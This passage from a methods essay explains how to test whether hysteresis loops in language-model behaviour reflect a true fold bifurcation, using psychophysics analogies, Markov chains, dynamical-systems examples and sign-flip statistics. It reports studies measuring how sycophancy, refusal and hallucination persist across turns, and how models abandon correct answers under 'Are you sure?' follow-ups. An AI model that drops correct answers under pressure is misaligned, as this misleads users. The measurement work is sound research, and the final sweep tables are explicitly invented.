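**Reply replacement** keeps the earlier prompts but changes the model's earlier replies. The experimenter can pair the formal and casual prompts with formal and casual replies in all four combinations, then end each conversation with the same level-5 prompt. The model is continuing its own style if the final reply depends on the inserted replies, and following the user's style if it depends on the earlier prompts.

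The inserted replies should come from the same model and have similar lengths, and the software must recompute the stored keys and values from the edited text. Even then, a casual answer to a formal request may be unusual input for the model. Swapping replies between two runs of the same kind shows how much the replacement alone changes the results.

**A restart from the middle** begins a new conversation at level 5 and continues upward or downward. In the example, 65 percent of replies at level 6 are casual after a restart, compared with 51 percent in the full upward conversation. The two conversations use the same prompt at level 6 and differ only in their history.

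The switch can also come early instead of late, which is called negative hysteresis. Lopresti-Goodman, Turvey and Frank (2013), in *Negative hysteresis in the behavioral dynamics of the affordance “graspable”*, studied it in people choosing between one-handed and two-handed grasps. A model could behave similarly if it responded to a moderately casual prompt as if it were more casual after several formal ones. This is another reason to record the signed gap between the curves, not the absolute one.

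### Reporting only at the end

Psychologists have long measured thresholds with the method of limits, in which they raise a stimulus until the observer reports a change, then lower it until the observer reports a change back. One weakness is that an observer who has pressed the same key many times may keep pressing it after what they see or hear has changed. The result looks like hysteresis in perception, even though only the response has persisted.

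Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, describe a way to avoid this problem. Each trial stops after a different number of steps, and the observer reports only at the end whether the percept changed. Upward and downward trials come in random order. Comparing trials that stop at different values shows where the percept changed.

The method was first used with pairs of dots that alternate between opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle. People see either vertical or horizontal motion, never both. The ratio of the rectangle's height to its width rose from 0.5 to 2 or fell from 2 to 0.5, in steps of 0.25. When the ratio reached 1.25, one participant had seen only horizontal motion in every downward trial and only vertical motion in most upward trials.

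Observers might still guess that something had changed because a trial was long. A later experiment, on whether people saw motion or none, made all trials the same length by repeating the first value. One participant still showed hysteresis. At the middle value, this participant continued to see motion in 90 percent of the downward trials and continued to see none in 58 percent of the upward trials.

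Tuller's *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes* describes another test for habit. Inserting a short silence after the "s" in "say" makes people hear "stay". Tuller and colleagues varied the silence from 0 to 76 milliseconds in 4-millisecond steps. If a listener switched at the sixth sound, the next trial played the first sound five times and then the sixth. The listener heard the first word just as many times as before, but without the gradual change. Hysteresis became more frequent only with gradual change, which is strong evidence against explaining it as simple repetition of a response.

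This test also works well for prompts. The experimenter can give the level-0 prompt five times and then jump to level 5. If the final reply matches the one from the gradual upward conversation, the number of formal exchanges may be enough to explain the effect; if it doesn't, the levels in between matter.

Reporting only at the end is harder to transfer to language models. If the model answers every prompt, its earlier answers stay in its input even when only the last reply is scored. The experimenter has to stop the model from answering the earlier prompts, for example by inserting the same short acknowledgement after each one. Comparing these conversations with ones in which the model answers every prompt shows how much its own replies contribute to any hysteresis.

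The timing of the instruction to answer only the last prompt may also matter. In *Hysteresis in Audiovisual Synchrony Perception*, some participants did not know which stimulus they would have to judge until the sequence ended, while others saw a cue 800 milliseconds before that stimulus. With a language model, an instruction placed before the series can affect how the model processes every prompt, while one placed after it leaves the stored keys and values of the earlier prompts unchanged.

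The comparison with human perception has a more basic limit, because a model's earlier replies are part of the state it carries forward. A person can hold a percept without reporting it, so removing the earlier reports leaves the percept in place, but removing a model's earlier replies changes the system. If the hysteresis loop disappears without those replies, they were needed to sustain it, but the loop was not necessarily an artifact.

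Psychologists have also tried to isolate the effect of earlier decisions. In a control task in *Same stimulus, same temporal context, different percept?*, participants chose an orientation for a random dot pattern that suggested none, then judged an ambiguous pattern. The closest equivalent with a model is to keep the prompts neutral and insert formal or casual replies, so that any difference in the final reply comes only from the inserted replies.

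An experimenter testing a language model, unlike one testing a human observer, can copy the conversation at any point, ask a test question in the copy and then discard the copy. This gives a reading at every level without the test answers affecting later readings. The model's ordinary replies stay in the main conversation, so they can still have an effect.

A sweep can also hold its final value for several steps. Hock and Schöner (2023), in *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects*, gradually changed the contrast of a faint line. Hysteresis was significant when the final contrast appeared once but not when it appeared four times. However, observers reported whether visibility had changed at any time during the trial, so the extra presentations also gave them more chances to report a change. For a conversation, scoring the register of the last reply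 is better than checking whether the model ever switched.

### Behaviors that persist across turns

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) introduced History-Echoes, a framework for measuring how often a behavior continues from one turn to the next. They tested hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. Each question in a conversation resembled the one before it. They used keyword matching to detect the behavior in replies, and a manual check found an error rate of 6.5 percent.

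Their measure of persistence is the probability that the behavior continues if the last reply showed it, plus the probability that it stays absent if the last reply did not. The sum is 1 if the last reply makes no difference and 2 if the behavior never changes. The table gives the sums for similar questions in sequence, for shuffled questions, and for a test of Llama on questions that had produced both outcomes.

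| Behavior and dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Questions with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user's answer correct | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user's answer wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

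The first column cannot separate the effect of history from the effect of asking similar questions. If a model always refused questions on one topic and never refused questions on another, conversations that each stayed on one topic would give a sum of 2 even if the model had no access to earlier turns. Simhi and colleagues interpret the fall after shuffling as evidence that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but the sum would also fall if it came only from grouping similar questions together.

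The last column is better evidence that history affects the replies. The models always picked the most probable token, so a different reply to the same question had to come from different earlier text. The effect is small for hallucination, and for refusal it is much smaller than in the first column, although the two columns cover different models and questions. The earlier questions and the earlier replies both differed, and reply replacement would show which caused the change.

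Simhi and colleagues then looked for a link to the models' internal geometry. They took the activations at the first token of each answer, 85 percent of the way through the network. They averaged these separately for replies with and without the behavior, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 34 to 67 for refusal.

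Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles were associated with greater persistence (a rank correlation of 0.78). Simhi and colleagues describe this as a geometric trap, but note that the correlation does not establish a cause. The points also form groups by behavior, so much of the correlation may come from refusal being high on both measures. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but barely changed the angles, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in one behavior.

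They also measured persistence in two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out the refusal datasets. The sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, broadly similar to those of the open models. The researchers had no access to the closed models' internal activations.

### Answer changes without a fold

He and colleagues' follow-up experiment shows how a simple probability model can describe changing answers. They treated each answer as either correct or incorrect and estimated two probabilities from 80 percent of the questions. One, p, is the chance that a correct answer becomes incorrect at the next turn, and the other, q, is the chance that an incorrect answer becomes correct. This is a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. If p and q stay constant, accuracy approaches

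q / (p + q)

whatever its starting value. For example, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the long-run accuracy is 33 percent. A group of questions that starts at 60 percent correct falls to 34 percent after nine turns, while one that starts at 10 percent rises to 32 percent. Each turn multiplies the distance from the long-run value by 1 − p − q, here 0.7.

He et al. found both kinds of change. Accuracy fell on most datasets, but GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 2 percentage points from roughly 10 percent. In simulations on the remaining 20 percent of the math questions, the chain came within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4.1-nano's tenth-turn accuracy with "Think again" and within 3.8 points of Gemini's.

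As a control, they repeated 500 of the math questions to Gemini nine times without a follow-up. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, so the decline came mainly from the follow-ups, not from repetition or a longer conversation.

The long-run values are less certain than the short-run fit. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy fell from 41.4 percent to a minimum of 36.4 percent over the nine observed follow-ups, but the chain predicts an eventual 25.8 percent. This forecast assumes the switching probabilities stay the same far beyond those nine follow-ups.

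The made-up example of formal and casual replies is also a two-state Markov chain at each level. Its switching probabilities change smoothly with the level, and at any fixed level the chain has only one long-run share of casual replies. The loop in that example therefore comes from slow relaxation and doesn't require a fold.

Conversely, a chain that fits the data well does not rule out two stable states, because a two-state chain with very small switching probabilities also describes a bistable system with rare random crossings. Simhi and colleagues' measure of persistence equals 1 plus the share of a difference that remains after one turn. If the same share remained after each turn, even the 1.59 for refusal would leave only about 7 percent after five turns. They also found small additional effects from replies two and three turns back, so the true decline may be slower.

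Fitting one chain to many questions can also hide differences between them. Accuracy may level off because the model keeps changing some answers and never changes others. The earlier test with two starting texts can show whether a particular question has two lasting answers. Here, the experimenter starts one run with a correct first answer and another with an incorrect one, then repeats the same follow-up in both.

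## Deciding whether a measured loop is evidence of a fold

A gap between the upward and downward sweeps can have several causes other than a fold. Five tests help narrow them down. They are ordered from least to most work, and each is worth running only if the earlier results still allow a fold.

| Test | Result expected at a fold | What this result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score single runs on a continuous scale | Individual runs still jump | A jump created by a cutoff in the score |
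| 2. Start from two different states at the same setting | The two groups of runs stay apart | A steep response that settles quickly |
| 3. Wait much longer | They still stay apart | Slow relaxation toward one attractor |
| 4. Carry the old state past the jump | It does not survive there | Basin crossing |
| 5. Measure recovery before the jump | The multiplier approaches +1 along a square-root curve | Most other ways of losing a stable state |

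### Jumps that come from the score

A score with a cutoff can jump while the behavior changes smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes such a score as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is the underlying continuous quantity and τ the cutoff. Suppose a judge rates how casual each reply is, from 0 to 1, and counts it as casual above 0.5. If the ratings at each setting have a standard deviation of 0.03 and their average rises from 0.44 to 0.56, the share of casual replies goes from 2 to 98 percent.

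Scores that count an answer as correct only when every part is correct have a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) analyzes answers with k parts, each correct with probability s. If the parts are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability s^k. With ten parts, increasing s from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 3 to 60 percent.

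This problem became well known through a debate about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps come from nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). When they replotted results with continuous metrics, they found mostly smooth curves. They also accepted that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

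Later work found sharp changes that remain when performance is scored on a continuous scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions by the probability of the correct answer and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both scores still improved noticeably only after the model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over examples, and the trained models still fell into two groups. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not all.

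None of this work demonstrates a fold. Du and colleagues found a threshold in a curve, which a system with one attractor can also produce. The two groups of models are closer to what a sweep should look for, because an average over runs can rise gradually even if every run jumps. The first test therefore uses single runs as well as a continuous score.

Judge errors can also create jumps. Suppose a judge reports the behavior in a fraction f of the replies that lack it, and misses it in a fraction g of the replies that show it. A true share q then becomes

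f + (1 − f − g)q

The judge's error rates, f and g, can make the curve jump only if they change with the setting. Constant error rates just compress it. With a true share of 50 percent and both error rates at 5 percent, the judge reports 50 percent. If the text then becomes repetitive and the judge starts to miss 60 percent of cases, the reported share drops to 22.5 percent, although the behavior hasn't changed. To check for this, people can rate a sample of replies from each side of the jump without knowing the setting.

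In a single run, an isolated judging error looks like a brief switch. A judge that is wrong 5 percent of the time will misread at least one of 20 replies in 64 percent of runs. Counting a switch only after three replies in a row agree reduces false switches to about 0.2 percent of runs, provided the errors are independent.

### Two starting states and a longer wait

The sweeps supply good starting states for the second test. At a setting near the middle of the loop, the experimenter takes the final state from each upward and downward run, holds the setting constant and lets them all continue. If the text is part of the state, a limited window is best, so that the gap can't persist just because the old text is still there.

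If the two groups soon meet, the system has one attractor and the original loop came from lag. If they stay apart, the next step is to double the wait several times. Near a single attractor, doubling the wait squares the fraction of the gap that remains. For example, if 40 percent remains after 10 replies, 16 percent should remain after 20 and about 3 percent after 40. With two attractors and few random crossings between them, the gap levels off instead.

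No finite wait can prove that a state lasts forever. Jones took 384 settings at which the soft-token loop had looked chaotic after a few hundred steps, and ran each for 100,000 steps. At 65 of them, the loop settled into a repeating cycle after between 600 and 97,500 steps. Experimenters who claim that two states persist should therefore report how long they watched each one.

### Following the old state past the jump

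Even when both states persist in the middle of the loop, the jump may only mark where runs cross from one basin to the other. To check, the experimenter starts runs in the old state just before the jump, moves the setting slightly past the jump, and sees whether the runs stay in that state. If they do, the old state still exists there, and the jump was a basin crossing rather than a fold.

If the old state survives, the experimenter can keep moving the setting until it no longer does, which shows where that state ends. With sampled text, the experimenter needs several runs at each setting, because a single run may leave the old state by chance.

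Jones gives three requirements for calling an edge in a sweep a basin boundary. The edge must change with the starting state, both attractors must exist on both sides of it, and a run that starts exactly on it must approach an unstable state between them. An experimenter using ordinary text can check the first two but would struggle to check the third.

The lower end of a loop needs a separate test, with the other state and the opposite direction, because the two ends may have different causes.

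### Signs that a fold is near

By the normal form described earlier, 1 minus the multiplier shrinks as the square root of the distance to a fold, so its square should fall along a straight line. The English state in the feedback rule with K = 1.5 gives these values:

| h | Multiplier | 1 − multiplier | (1 − multiplier)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.214 |
| 0.15 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.122 |
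| 0.18 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.061 |
| 0.20 | 0.869 | 0.131 | 0.017 |

A straight line through the squared values at h = 0.15 and 0.18 reaches zero at h = 0.210, close to the true fold at 0.2075. A line through the unsquared values reaches zero at 0.252. An experimenter can therefore use squared values measured well before the fold to forecast where it is, then continue the sweep to check the forecast.

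The score also approaches its final value along a square-root curve, so it changes fastest just before the jump. After the fold, delays scale as 1/√d, as described earlier.

With text, the experimenter can estimate the multiplier μ from the random variation in a long run at one setting. If each reply multiplies a deviation by μ and adds fresh noise, the correlation between scores k replies apart is proportional to μ^k. Scoring errors that are independent from one reply to the next weaken all these correlations by the same factor. Dividing the correlation between scores two replies apart by the correlation between scores one reply apart cancels that factor and gives μ. The estimate needs a lot of data, since even with no scoring errors, 100 replies determine a multiplier of 0.87 only to within about 0.1.

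Slow recovery alone is weak evidence of a fold, because recovery is also slow where the response is steep but reversible. It takes several measurements on the way to the jump to tell whether the multiplier is approaching 1 or levelling off below it.

### Loops that end in other bifurcations

A hysteresis loop between two attractors need not end in a fold, because a stable state can also become unstable without disappearing. In *Hysteresis bifurcation and application to delayed Fitzhugh-Nagumo neural systems*, Chen and Campbell (2020) classify loops by the bifurcations that produce them. One of their examples is

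dx/dt = px + x³ − x⁵

where p is the control parameter. The state x = 0 is stable while p is negative. As p rises to 0, two unstable states close in on it from either side and make it unstable, so the system jumps to x = 1 or x = −1. As p falls again, the system stays in its new state until p = −0.25, where that state ends in a fold at x = ±0.71.

This loop has a fold at its lower end and a subcritical pitchfork at its upper end. In a subcritical pitchfork, the unstable states exist before the bifurcation, so there is no stable state nearby when the old one loses stability. At the pitchfork (p = 0), the multiplier reaches +1, as it does at a fold, but 1 minus the multiplier falls linearly rather than along a square-root curve.

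A pitchfork requires exact symmetry between x and −x, which few behaviors of a language model probably have. Adding a constant 0.01 to the right-hand side of the equation breaks this symmetry and turns the upper end of the loop into a fold at p ≈ −0.087. Bifurcations that don't require symmetry are more serious alternatives to a fold.

In *Bistability, Bifurcations and Chaos in the Mackey-Glass Equation*, Duruisseaux and Humphries (2022) found a jump caused by a subcritical period doubling rather than a fold. The equation models the concentration of blood cells, whose production depends on the concentration some time earlier. They increased this delay in steps of 0.0001, starting each calculation from the previous solution. The solution followed a stable cycle up to a delay of 2.67 and then jumped to chaos. The cycle still existed beyond that point, but it had become unstable when an unstable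 cycle of about twice its period merged with it.

On the way back, the solution should have stayed chaotic down to a delay of about 2.57, but it kept returning to the cycle early, often close to 2.67, probably because of small numerical errors. Duruisseaux and Humphries established the bistability by starting every calculation from the same constant history. This led to chaos at most delays between 2.563 and 2.67, where the cycle was also stable.

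At another setting of the same equation, carrying the solution over from a neighboring setting revealed a chaotic attractor that starting from the constant history had missed. Experimenters should therefore run both kinds of sweep when possible, since either one can miss an attractor.

The same equation can also lose an attractor through a boundary crisis. In one region, the chaotic attractor appears to grow until it touches the unstable cycle on the border of its basin, which destroys it. At parameter values beyond the crisis, a run can wander for a long time where the attractor used to be and then leave at an unpredictable moment. By contrast, without noise, runs that enter the slow region past a fold at the same point take the same time to cross it.

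Small disturbances help distinguish a fold from a period doubling. Near a fold, the multiplier is close to +1, so a disturbed state usually returns steadily from one side. Near a period doubling, the multiplier is close to −1, so the deviation changes sign on every cycle and successive scores can be negatively correlated.

The position of the basin border also helps distinguish a fold from the subcritical Hopf bifurcation described earlier. *Using the basin entropy to explore bifurcations* (2023) explains that in the Hopf case, the shrinking unstable cycle is the border. Small pushes in opposite directions can therefore both dislodge the system. At a fold, the border approaches from one side only. In the K = 1.5 rule at h = 0.20, for example, the English state is at m = −0.65 and the border is at −0.50, so raising m by 0.2 sends the system to French, but lowering it by 0.2 does not.

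### When noise hides the fold

Random sampling can push a system out of a state well before the sweep reaches the fold where that state disappears. If each step of the K = 1.5 rule adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the system would stay in the English state for an average of roughly 90,000 steps at h = 0.15 and 400 steps at h = 0.18, according to a standard approximation for escapes near a fold.

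A sweep that changes h in increments of 0.01 and spends 100 steps at each setting would then typically jump near h = 0.19. With 10,000 steps at each setting, it would typically jump near 0.16, where the multiplier is still only 0.68. The experimenter would see an early jump that varies between runs, with little slowing beforehand, and would be right to interpret it as a basin crossing at that setting.

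Varying the dwell time helps to separate noise from lag. Without noise, slowing the sweep moves a late jump back toward the fold but not past it, whereas with noise the jump keeps moving to earlier settings.

To look for the fold itself, the experimenter can start many runs in the old state at several settings and record how long each run stays there. Close to a fold, the logarithm of the average wait is roughly proportional to d^(3/2), where d is now the distance before the fold. Fitting this relation gives only a rough estimate of where the fold lies, because the fit must also estimate the noise strength.

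Reducing sampling noise may not restore the slow passage past the fold. In Jones's loop, averaging 64 sampled tokens instead of eight lengthened the pauses near the fold from 7.8 steps to only 10.5, compared with 120 steps without sampling.

### Counting runs instead of settings

If y↑ and y↓ are the scores on the upward and downward sweeps at setting s, the signed area of the loop is

A = ∫ (y↓ − y↑) ds

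Loops with different shapes can have the same area. For example, a gap of 0.2 over ten units gives the same area as a gap of 2 over one unit. If the curves cross, positive and negative parts of the area can also cancel. The experimenter should therefore also report the largest gap and the positions of the jumps.

Each run provides one independent value of the loop's area, however many settings it includes. In a continued sweep, one odd reply can move a run into the other state and change its score at every later setting. If the downward curve is higher at all 20 settings of a single run, treating the settings as independent would give a two-sided p-value of 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002, even though one odd reply may have caused the whole difference.

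*When Regulation Has Memory*, a 2026 study of a simulated agent, handles this correctly by computing an area for each run. The agent adjusts the strength of its own stabilization, called the gain, to keep its uncertainty near a moving target. The study compares an agent that stabilizes itself before each disturbance with one that does so afterward, using 30 pairs of runs that each share a random seed, which removes much of the variation due to chance. The agent that reacted afterward needed more gain on average at all nine combinations of disturbance strength and initial gain. At least 93 percent of pairs showed this difference in eight of the combinations, and 63 percent did in the ninth.

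These pairs compare two kinds of agent, so they do not test whether the upward and downward sweeps differ. The evidence for hysteresis comes from the loop areas, but the study did not vary the sweep speed, so the loop could be mostly due to lag. At each step, the gain changes by 0.0002 times the difference between the uncertainty and its target, plus a term for how fast the uncertainty is changing. At a steady difference of 0.1, the gain would need 5,000 steps, a third of the upward sweep, to change by 0.1.

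With a language model, sharing a seed helps less, because once two texts differ, the same random number can select different tokens. A better pair is one run that sweeps up and then down and another that sweeps down and then up, with the same requests at each setting. A steady drift in the score adds to the loop's area in one run and subtracts the same amount in the other, so averaging the two areas cancels it.

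Suppose there are eight such pairs. If history has no effect, each pair's average area is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sign-flip test tries all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. If all eight areas are positive, only the all-positive and all-negative combinations qualify, so the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with eight pairs. If the area closest to zero is negative and the rest are positive, the p-value is 4/256. With five pairs, the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.063, however large the loop is.

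A small p-value means the loop is repeatable. It doesn't rule out lag, which is just as repeatable, or a confound such as the answer lengths in Rao and colleagues' fine-tuning data.

For counts, such as how many runs stay in a state, the Wilson interval works well with small samples. If a fraction p of n runs stay, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent. If 12 of 24 runs stay, the interval is 0.31 to 0.69, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to more than two thirds. If all 24 stay, it is 0.86 to 1, which still allows one run in seven to leave. These figures assume that the 24 runs come from 24 separate sweeps. Copying one final state 24 times shows how stable that particular state is, but the sweeps still count as one.

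### Four invented sweeps

The invented results in the table below show how the tests work together. In each case, an experimenter sweeps steering strength, measured as a percentage of the activation norm, and scores replies from −1 (English) to +1 (French). The gaps come from eight matched pairs of runs. The persistence tests use another 24 runs starting in each state, taken from separate sweeps. The verdicts for C and D apply only to the upward jump.

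| Invented result | Sweep A | Sweep B | Sweep C | Sweep D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward change in single runs | Steep but continuous | Steep but continuous | Jumps, between 9% and 17% | Jumps, between 13.8% and 14.3% |
| Gap at the middle setting after 10, 40 and 160 replies | 0.02, −0.03, 0.01 | 0.48, 0.06, 0.01 | 1.50, 1.31, 0.88 | 1.61, 1.58, 1.60 |
| Sign-flip p-value after 10 replies | 0.62 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
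| Two starting states at the middle setting | Meet within 5 replies | Meet after about 60 replies | 22 of 24 and 23 of 24 stay for 60 replies | All stay for 160 replies |
| English state carried just past the upward jump | No separate state to carry | No separate state to carry | 21 of 24 stay for 60 replies | 0 of 24 stay |
| Multiplier of the English state before the jump | At most 0.55 | At most 0.93 | About 0.60 throughout | 0.72, 0.80 and 0.86 at 12%, 13% and 13.5%; squared line reaches zero near 14% |
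| Verdict | Reversible | Lagging | Basin crossing; a fold may lie further on | Fold |
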